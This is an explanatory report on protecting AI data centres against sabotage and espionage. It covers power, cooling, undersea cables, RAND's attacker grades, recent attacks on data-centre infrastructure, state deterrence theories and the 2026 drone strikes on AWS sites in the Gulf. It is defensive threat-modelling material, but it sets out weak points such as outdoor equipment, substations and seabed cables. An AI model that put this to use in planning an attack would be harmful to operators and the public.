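# Physical security of AI data centres against sabotage and espionage, and the lessons of undersea cable damage in the Baltic Sea

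## What an AI data centre is made of and what it depends on

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses specialised chips, which companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models or run them for users. Its owners have to guard it against sabotage, meaning damage intended to disable the site or delay its work, and against espionage. A spy's most valuable target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Both threats extend beyond the site's perimeter. A site stops working when it loses electricity, cooling or its network links, and some of those links run along the seabed.

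Between 2022 and 2026, a series of incidents in the Baltic Sea damaged gas pipelines, power cables and data cables, and investigators in several countries had to work out which were accidents. These are the best-documented recent cases of damage to the kind of infrastructure that data centres rely on. How far their lessons apply to a data centre depends on what it contains and what it draws from outside.

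### Chips, racks and cooling

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Technicians mount them in servers and stack the servers in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the industry, describes a common Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre typically draws about 10 kilowatts.

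The chips sit this close together because they constantly exchange intermediate results. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes very fast links that join the chips within a rack and a second high-speed network that joins a site's racks into one machine.

Air cannot carry away this much heat from such a small space, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the room to chillers that work like large refrigerators. Some chillers release the heat through towers where water evaporates, and others blow outside air over their coils. Either way, the equipment that releases the heat has to stand in the open, and if it fails, the chips must stop even if the electricity is still on.

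If a building is damaged but its chips survive, the need for liquid cooling also limits where the owner can move them. AI racks draw 30 to 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In *AI Sovereignty*, the study behind that article, Clancy and Naugle (2026) write that older data centres may need major upgrades before they can take such equipment.

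### Power and control systems

Electricity usually reaches the site over high-voltage lines and enters through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, the equipment that connects and interrupts circuits, then divides the supply between the buildings. IFP, an American think tank, notes that a data centre needs large transformers and sometimes its own new substation. Buyers can wait a long time for a large transformer, which makes it one of the harder parts to replace.

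Many of the newest sites also generate their own power, typically with gas turbines, either while they wait for a grid connection or alongside one. This makes them less dependent on the grid but dependent on a gas pipeline. If the main supply fails, diesel generators take over, usually with batteries to cover the seconds before the engines start.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute studies data centres from satellite images and permits, says that owners often install enough backup generators to carry the full peak load, but that some install much less, increasingly so at the largest sites. Air-pollution law also limits generator use in the United States, where, according to Epoch AI, gigawatt-scale generators may reach a major permitting threshold after only a few hours of running. Diesel backup at that scale is therefore suited only to short outages.

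Computers and sensors run the pumps, chillers, breakers and generators. Engineers call these control systems operational technology, to distinguish them from the computers that do the site's main work. Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side into four zones (computing, storage, user access and management) and leave the operational technology, the buildings, the suppliers and the staff to separate work. For a defender this division is a little artificial, because someone who gains control of the cooling can stop the computing without access to the chips.

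Problems on the grid can disrupt a data centre, and a data centre can also cause problems on the grid. During training, tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs calculate in step. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing their power use, reports that large clusters may drop 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Ordinary cloud computing consists of millions of small unrelated jobs, so its total demand changes gradually over minutes or hours. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that AI campuses put hundreds of megawatts, sometimes gigawatts, of this synchronised load behind a single substation.

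A brief fault on the grid can also disconnect many data centres at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes a fault on one 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States in July 2024, after which about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load, spread over about 25 to 30 substations, left the grid. This doesn't mean that computing stopped, since data centres have backup power for such events. But the case shows that data centres with separate substations can still be exposed to a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

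### Why so much sits in one place

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the world's largest as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

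These figures are estimates of capacity, not measurements of use. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and errors of that size could change the order of the top three. A site also draws more power than its computers do, because cooling and other equipment need electricity too. Epoch AI's model adds 20 to 40 per cent at peak for this by default.

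Epoch AI's cost model assumes that each gigawatt of computing power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion buys servers and networks and $12 billion pays for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, New Carlisle would cost roughly $39 billion, including about $27 billion for equipment inside the halls. A fire could therefore destroy most of the site's value even if it left the walls standing.

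Companies accept this concentration mainly because training is easier at one site. Splitting a training job between distant sites lets a company use spare electricity in several places, but it adds network links that can fail and makes the work harder to coordinate. Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for about another two years, but said this was far from clear. By its count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

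Owners choose sites more for cheap and plentiful power than for closeness to users. They can build far from cities because a signal takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York through fibre, while a model may need around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Even at a remote site, the rows of chillers, generators and a substation are visible in commercial satellite images, so security planners have to assume that an attacker knows where the site is.

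### What training and inference lose when they stop

Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The same campus may do both, but an interruption affects each differently.

*MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, notes that the failure of a single GPU can halt an entire training job running across tens of thousands of them. Operators expect such failures, so they regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current model and the data needed to continue training. After a failure, they restart from the latest checkpoint and repeat any training done since it was saved.

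If *N* chips save a checkpoint every *T* hours, a failure wastes an average of *N* × *T*/2 chip-hours of work, because it falls on average halfway between two checkpoints. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure wasted an average of 4,096 GPU-hours, or 15 minutes of work by the whole cluster. Meta reported 419 failures in a 54-day run, about one every three hours, and repeating the lost work would have cost up to $15 million at cloud prices.

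Stopping a training run briefly therefore achieves little, because operators already deal with several stops a day. The length of the outage matters far more. In a full day without power, the same cluster loses 96 times as much computing time as in the average rollback.

This holds only if the checkpoint survives. Some systems keep recent checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines, which is quick and protects against the failure of one server, but those copies are lost if the whole site loses power. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads checkpoints over several tiers of storage, so that there is a suitable copy to restart from after either a small crash or a cluster-wide outage. At least one copy has to be in another building to protect against a fire. Every copy contains the model weights at that point in training, so each one is also another place from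 which they could be stolen.

A failure during inference destroys less work than one during training, but it must be fixed faster. While a model writes an answer, the chips hold a working memory of the conversation, which can reach several gigabytes according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). If the machine fails, that memory is lost. The simplest remedy, which *LUMEN* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to process the interrupted request again from the start on a working machine. *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) explains that the recovery method used in training does not suit inference, because users' requests expire while a large model reloads from storage, a delay that a training run can tolerate.

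Inference can move between sites. *HACO* (2026) documents that Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock already offer to send requests to whichever of several regions has capacity. A region is a provider's group of data centres in one part of the world. If a site fails, users may not notice, provided the other sites have enough idle chips to take over its work, which is hard to ensure for the very largest sites. Every site that might answer a request also needs a copy of the model's weights, so protecting the service against sabotage in this way increases the number of places from which the weights could be stolen.

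### How undersea cables work

Both kinds of work need a network, and undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of the data that moves between continents, according to TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 607 cable systems in service and another 102 planned.

A cable has pairs of glass fibres at its centre, each fibre about as thin as a human hair. Lasers at one end send pulses of light down the fibres, and receivers at the other end turn the pulses back into data. A metal conductor around the fibres carries electricity to amplifiers along the route, and insulation and protective layers surround the conductor. In deep water the cable is 17 to 21 millimetres in diameter, about as thick as a garden hose, according to *Submarine cables and marine biodiversity* (Calhoun, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers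 add steel wire armour to the sections near the shore.

Surveyors first choose a cable route that avoids fishing grounds, anchorages, steep slopes and geological faults. A ship then feeds the cable out over its stern. In water deeper than about 1,500 metres, the cable rests on the seabed. In shallower water, crews usually bury it, using a plough that cuts a furrow or jets of water that loosen the sediment. TeleGeography gives a typical burial depth of 1 to 3 metres near the shore. The whole Baltic is shallower than 1,500 metres, so its cables lie where ships anchor and trawl. Burial and armour reduce the danger, but a large ship can break through any armour if it drags a heavy enough anchor with enough force. The world's undersea cables have about 200 faults a year.

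At the coast, crews often drill a duct under the beach and pull the undersea cable through it to a landing station, the building where it joins the land network. Fibre on land then carries the data to the data centre. Several cables may share one landing station or one roadside trench, so network planners look for route diversity, meaning paths that share no cable, corridor or building.

A cable's advertised capacity can overstate what is available in an emergency. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes potential capacity, which assumes the owner has installed all possible equipment at the ends, from lit capacity, which is the capacity in operation. Owners usually add equipment as demand grows. When one cable breaks, its traffic has to fit into the lit capacity of the others.

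The locations of a data centre and its users determine how much it depends on undersea cables. A site in Texas that serves American users can lose every Atlantic cable and still do most of its work, but a site in Finland that serves German customers depends heavily on cables in the Baltic. C-Lion1, the direct cable between Finland and Germany, is 1,173 kilometres long and has eight fibre pairs.

Data cables share the seabed with power cables, which carry electricity between national grids, and with gas pipelines. Estlink 2, a power cable, and Balticconnector, a gas pipeline, both run between Finland and Estonia. The three kinds of line are built differently and need different repair equipment, but one dragged anchor can cross several of them. A data centre near the coast may depend on data cables for its traffic, power cables for its electricity and pipelines for the gas that fuels power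 stations on its grid.

### Two traffic figures

The harm from a cut cable depends on how much data the site needs to move. The two sizes below are round assumptions for later calculations, not descriptions of a real site or model. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a short word or part of one.

| What moves | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers from a large inference site | 10 million tokens a second, 4 bytes each | 40 megabytes a second, or 320 megabits a second (Mbit/s) |
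| One copy of a large model's weights | 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits |

An AI service generating ten million tokens a second is busy, with about 75,000 answers in progress at once if each runs at 100 words a second and every three words take four tokens. The text of those answers amounts to only about 0.32 gigabits a second. MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, can carry 224 terabits a second by TeleGeography's figures, which is 700,000 times as much. Real traffic would be larger, because every message carries addressing and encryption data and because users also send documents, images and video. Even if it were a hundred times larger, it would be 32 gigabits a second, about one part in 7,000 of the cable's capacity.

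The weights contain more data, but a company has to move them only once for each copy. A 10 Gbit/s connection carries a 1 TB copy in a little over 13 minutes. At 320 Mbit/s, the rate assumed for all the site's answers together, the same copy takes about seven hours.

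## Deciding which attackers to plan for

No owner can protect a data centre against every attacker, so planning begins with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what each attacker wants, what each can reach and what would follow if the attack succeeded. Owners use it to decide which defences to pay for, because each defence works against only some attackers. A fence keeps out trespassers but not a bribed technician, and background checks on technicians do not stop drones.

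Some attackers, such as a rival state, want to slow an AI programme. Some want to steal model weights or research methods. Others threaten damage unless somebody pays or changes a policy, and others want publicity.

How much damage an attacker has to do depends on their aim. Short stops barely slow a training run, so an attacker who wants delay must keep the site down for weeks or destroy equipment with a long lead time (the wait between order and delivery). An attacker who wants publicity needs only a fire that people can film. A thief wants the site to run normally, because an alarm could end the theft.

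### RAND's grades of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks attackers by the effort they can put into a single operation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker, and so on up the scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

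| Grade | Effort on one operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
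| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do, because they cover a single operation and leave out the tools, agents and legal powers that a state has built up over decades. RAND put insiders in OC3, even though they may have very little money, because it judged that stopping them costs about as much as stopping a crime syndicate. RAND is also less confident about the higher security levels. It says an SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

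RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation could carry out a given kind of attack, but an attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 5 per cent per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets, so an owner can't assume such an attack is very unlikely.

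The scores are least certain for the attacks where physical security matters most. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but their answers varied widely on break-ins, supply chains, human spies, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Several national security experts added that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

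Later work builds on the 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research methods, which thieves can obtain through conversations as well as files. They list 44 kinds of attack, up from 38 in the earlier report, and the experts at their workshop ranked human spying as the most serious category. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to bring American AI systems up to the highest level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

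RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights, so its grades do not apply to attacks that destroy a site or stop it working. A person with $1,000 and a few days has almost no chance of stealing weights from a well-run company, but could still set fire to equipment outside the building. Even a site that protects its weights to SL5 could burn down. An owner therefore needs to rate each attacker's ability to sabotage the site separately from their ability to steal weights.

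### Protests, online threats and violence

Most opponents of data centres break no law. In *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*, Morales (2026) counted arrests at data-centre protests up to early August and found that most of those arrested had acted peacefully and broken only petty rules. But opposition has become more hostile in some places. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe threats to local officials as well as arrests of residents at public meetings. A security team that treats everyone at such a meeting as a suspect will waste effort and probably make new enemies.

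Online threats are a separate kind of evidence. The Soufan Center, an American organisation that studies terrorism, surveyed comments about new data centres and reported in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that threats to sabotage them had multiplied over the previous year. Many commenters wanted to destroy the centres before losing their livelihoods to them, and many named chief executives and referred to their wealth. Others objected to pollution, surveillance or rising electricity prices, and some drew on older extremist ideas. The Soufan Center doesn't count the threats or estimate how many came from people able to act on them. It expected violence but had no American attack on an AI data centre to report at the time.

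Attacks followed within months. On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a data-centre project in his district less than a week earlier. On 10 April a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then walked to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to investigators, he carried a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

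A later case involved infrastructure. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that a grand jury in Arizona indicted a 23-year-old man over an explosion on 21 June at a substation in Mesa that supplies data centres. Prosecutors say that he burned himself while installing the device and called the emergency services. The explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage. KJZZ does not mention any interruption at the data centres. It also gives no motive, so the case is firm evidence of an attack on the data centres' power supply but not yet of anti-AI violence.

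*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, goes further and claims that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. This general claim is weaker evidence than an indictment that gives a date and place.

In both April cases the attacker went to a private house, and the Arizona explosion was at a utility's substation. None of these attacks reached a computer hall. Attackers without special access tend to choose targets they can get to, so stronger protection in one place may push them towards another. If a company gives its chief executive bodyguards and its campus a better fence, the local councillor and the power line become relatively easier targets, and a threat model that covers only the campus would leave them out.

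Violence against people who work on new technology is also much older than AI. The FBI estimated that the Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of radical environmentalists, and its allies committed some 600 criminal acts in the United States between 1996 and 2002, causing over $43 million in damage, or about $72,000 per act. Most such attacks are small, but a network that keeps going for years can do a lot of damage in total.

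### Attacks in Europe and elsewhere

Confirmed attacks on working data centres in Europe are hard to find. The closest recent case is in the Netherlands, where police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data centre turned violent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, police also seized break-in tools and items they suspected protesters had stolen from a construction site. The tools suggest that some people came prepared to break in, but this is not evidence that the disorder stopped any computers.

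Saboteurs in Europe have had more success attacking the systems around industrial sites. In 2024 a far-left group called Vulkangruppe halted production at Tesla's car factory near Berlin by cutting its power supply. On 23 September 2026 arsonists attacked a Starlink satellite station in Poland, and Turkish police later made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. Neither target was a data centre, but data centres also need power and communications.

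During Nepal's 2025 protests, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to the Soufan Center. It wasn't an AI site, and the protesters were angry about corruption and unemployment. A data centre can be in danger because of what it represents, regardless of what its computers do.

### Insiders and criminals

An insider already has a pass, a knowledge of the routine and a reason to be in the room, all of which an outsider has to work for. In April 2026 prosecutors accused a man of setting fire to the distribution centre in Ontario, California, where he worked, after he complained about his pay. The fire caused an estimated $500 million of damage, over 3,000 times as much as the explosion in Arizona. The case had nothing to do with AI, and paper goods burn more readily than servers, but it shows that an attacker who is already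 inside needs little money to do serious damage.

The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches outnumber outside ones five to one. The same report says that American companies have no general federal duty to vet people with access to AI data centres or to report physical intrusions. The ratio may therefore be too high or too low. Owners still have good reason to plan for insiders in detail, since an insider can serve any of the four aims and may work for someone else, including a state. RAND's experts also agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they often disagreed about other dangers.

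Criminals want money, so they may steal valuable parts, sell a stolen model or threaten to cause damage unless the owner pays. Attackers tried this kind of extortion in 1974, when they blew up 14 electricity towers in the north-western United States and demanded $1 million. A data centre is a tempting target for extortion because even an hour of downtime is very expensive and the owner can afford to pay.

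### States in peacetime and war

A state can do everything that weaker attackers can do, and it can hide behind them. In a deniable attack, the attacker makes the damage look like an accident or conceals who ordered it. An explosion at the American embassy in Oslo in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible. ZDFheute's *Terrorverdacht* reports that Norwegian police arrested three brothers whom they had not known before. One of them admitted placing the bomb, according to his lawyer. Investigators were considering whether the men had acted for a state, and Iran's ambassador denied any part in it. The police had suspects and a confession within days but did not yet know who was behind the attack, and a data centre owner who finds a burnt transformer will usually have less evidence than they did.

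States also prepare for attacks they may never carry out. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese government hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to American power, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. CISA concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict over Taiwan. American Security Project adds that the FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, including a small-town electricity and water company in Massachusetts where the hackers stayed for ten months. A data centre with excellent security may still buy its power and water from a company like that.

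The American Security Project considers attacks on American sites more likely to come from people in the United States than from foreign states. It also considers rival states the most likely and most capable infiltrators of data centres. These judgements are consistent if most states would rather spy than destroy, since spying requires a working site and visible damage risks retaliation.

War removes much of that restraint. Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed in 2024 to have destroyed a data centre that served Russia's military and energy companies. Brian Levine, a former American cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centre operators could do very little to protect against a bomb dropped by a fighter jet (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026).

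### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Some analysts expect states to attack AI data centres even without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing to build the most powerful AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

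Their argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it didn't, so rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. They also argue that AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to defend. If every major power knows that the others can and would wreck a bid for dominance, none gains by making one.

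The paper describes a ladder of steps that a rival could take, starting with spying and moving on to covert interference with training, then open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally physical strikes. It recommends that states agree on the ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a war, and that companies build large data centres away from cities.

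Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but satellite images of a data centre show its size and cooling equipment and nothing about the model inside. A rival could strike too late, or strike a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, through hacked devices and recruited staff, and that inspections could reduce the uncertainty. This is plausible for today's companies but less so as security improves, because the protections that make a company at SL5 hard to steal from would also make it hard for a rival to monitor.

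Another objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. A strike on another country's soil is an act of war whatever its purpose, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. If the threat is too dangerous to carry out, it may not deter anyone. The ladder is meant to reduce this risk by letting a state begin with quiet interference and leave missiles as a last resort. But covert sabotage deters only if the victim realises what happened and who did it, so quiet attacks, though safer for the attacker, send a weaker warning.

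Dispersed computing is perhaps the hardest problem for MAIM. If a project spreads its training over many sites and keeps copies of the weights at all of them, losing one site does it little harm. Better methods also reduce the computing a project needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that needs a giant campus today would need one-eighth as much computing in two years. MAIM's defenders can reply that the leading project will still want the largest possible machine, and that hackers, unlike missiles, can follow a project from site to site. Epoch AI's guess that single-site training will remain normal for about two more years supports them for now.

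No state is publicly known to have held back its AI programme for fear of sabotage, so the theory remains untested. Iran's strikes don't test it either, since Iranian state media linked them to suspected American military use of the sites and did not mention a race for superintelligence. The theory still matters to planners because, if governments come to believe it, they will want agents and hidden access at their rivals' largest data centres years before they decide whether to use them.

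### The threat table

The table brings these attackers together. Its last column gives the question that each one raises for the owner's defences.

| Attacker | Mainly wants | Can probably reach | If the attack succeeds | Question for the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extremist | Publicity, sometimes delay | Outdoor equipment, power lines, the homes of staff and officials | Fire, a local outage, injury or death | How can the owner protect people and equipment outside the halls? |
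| Organised activists | Publicity, an end to construction | Building sites, entrances, supply lines | Days of disruption, sometimes serious damage | How can guards stop a break-in without treating protest as an attack? |
| Criminals | Money | Valuable parts, suppliers, poorly protected control systems | Theft, a ransom demand, an outage | How soon would the owner notice, and could the site run without what was lost? |
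| Insider | Revenge, money or an end to the project | Halls, control rooms, passwords, sometimes weights | A large fire, a long outage or a stolen model | What can one person do alone? |
| State acting deniably | Theft, delay, access for later use | All of the above, plus hardware suppliers and undersea cables | Theft that nobody notices, or damage that looks accidental | What records would show what happened? |
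| State at war | Destruction, coercion | The whole site from the air, power stations, several sites at once | Loss of the site, perhaps of a region | What must survive elsewhere? |

The rows overlap, since a state may pay a criminal or recruit an insider, and an extremist may work at the site. The table can therefore help an owner decide which defences are needed, but it is a poor guide to who was responsible for an attack.

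### Likely small attacks and rare large ones

A planner with a limited budget has to choose between guarding against fairly likely attacks and guarding against rare but ruinous ones. The usual method is to multiply the yearly chance of each attack by the loss it would cause. The chances below are assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody has a reliable record of how often such attacks happen.

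A site the size of New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion at Epoch AI's rates. If somebody damaged its power supply as badly as in the Arizona case once every ten years, at a repair cost of $150,000, the average loss would be $15,000 a year. If the chance of an attack destroying the whole site were one in 10,000 a year, the average loss from that would be $3.9 million a year. That is 260 times as much, although the attack is 1,000 times less likely.

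A planner who counts only repair bills will underrate small attacks, however, because idle equipment also costs money. If the $27 billion of equipment in the halls has a useful life of five years, every idle day wastes about $15 million of it. A small attack that stops the site for one day then costs an average of $1.5 million a year, which narrows the gap between the two threats to less than three to one. If the true chance of total destruction is one in 100,000, the small attack is the greater danger. Planners can't estimate the chance of rare attacks to within a factor of ten, so they can't use this calculation to settle which threat is worse.

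Planners can also compare how much their spending would reduce the harm from each kind of attacker. A few million dollars spent on guards, cameras and spare parts could greatly reduce the harm from a lone arsonist, but would hardly affect the outcome of a missile strike, which only a government can try to prevent. The sensible way for an owner to prepare for war is to limit the loss by keeping copies of important work and some spare computing power in another region.

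Theft needs a separate decision from sabotage, because an owner can rebuild a substation but can't take back stolen weights. The right security level depends on what a thief could do with the model, so a company may reasonably choose SL4 for its most capable model and SL2 for an older one. The threat model should also list the attacks the owner will not try to stop and name the person who accepted that risk.

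## Protecting the site against drones, fire and break-ins

Most data centres have fences, guards and fire alarms to protect them against intruders and accidents, but these did not stop Iranian drones from damaging three data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, analysts believe this was the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a very large data centre run by an American company. Amazon's notices to customers are the best public record so far of how such a building fails and how long repairs take.

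### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. The next day, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) caught fire. In its first notice, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck the building. Firefighters switched off both the main power supply and the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on. It expected to need several hours.

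Nearly 36 hours after it first reported problems, Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack, another technology news site. By then it had also lost a second data centre in the UAE to a direct hit and one in Bahrain to a strike nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, as well as water damage from putting out the fires.

Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account of an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained, reports that a direct hit on one of the UAE buildings put 14 racks of servers out of service and affected five others. Water also leaked into the building, and the cooling failed. If these second-hand figures are right, the drone itself disabled a small part of the equipment, and the loss of power and cooling stopped much of the rest.

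A cloud region consists of several availability zones, separate groups of data centres built so that one can fail without the others. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and some services in the third had problems because they depended on the other two. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* lists rented servers, file storage and databases among the services affected. Nearly 60 AWS services failed, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, and some banks had trouble operating. The disruption stayed within the Middle East, unlike some earlier AWS software faults that caused failures around the world.

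| Place | After the first strikes | By 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, the two zones that drones hit | Both badly impaired | Data held only in one of them lost for good; work continuing on the other |
| UAE, third zone | Running, with some services affected | Work continuing |
| Bahrain | One zone damaged in March; a second failed in April, which took the region offline | Data held only in this region lost for good; next update due in early 2027 |

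At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several more months. Centrum.cz attributes the delay partly to further attacks and partly to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Bahrain suffered most from the later attacks. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a second drone attack there in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes a later cruise missile strike, after which Iranian state media claimed that the site was no longer a working data centre.

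On 15 September Amazon admitted that it could not recover some customers' data. It said in a notice that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Centrum.cz reports that the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved in one night and announced the next day that its services were fully back.

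### Why spare zones in the same region failed

Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that Amazon had generally set up its services so that losing one data centre would matter little. But the availability zones in an AWS region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other. They are far enough apart that a fire or a broken generator affects only one of them, but a state with many drones can reach them all.

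A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose each of three zones has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is then about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. Now suppose the only danger is war, which has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out each year and would give each zone an independent 50 per cent chance of failing. Each zone's yearly risk is now only 0.5 per cent, but the chance of losing at least two in the same year is also 0.5 per cent, about 17 times as high as in the first case.

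In the UAE, Amazon gave up on data that customers had kept in a single zone, which a copy in another zone might have saved. In Bahrain, it gave up on all data stored only in that region, so even customers who had followed the usual advice to use several zones could lose their data. They needed a copy in another region, which some could not easily arrange because of rules on keeping data within the country.

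Cloud companies are now offering a way around this problem. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive described customers' interest in a "digital embassy", where a country's data can move to a data centre abroad but stay under that country's control. Banks and some other customers would still need their regulators' approval.

The AWS buildings ran general cloud services. An AI training campus may be worse off because it often has no second zone. Its owner can save the work by keeping checkpoints in another region but cannot replace the lost chips as easily.

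### The effect on AI projects

The strikes have not stopped AI construction in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of major projects had generally continued, although insurance had become much more expensive. In March Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might attack, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government or investor in the region that helped AI companies involved in military action. Oracle is still opening data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is reluctant to say where they are.

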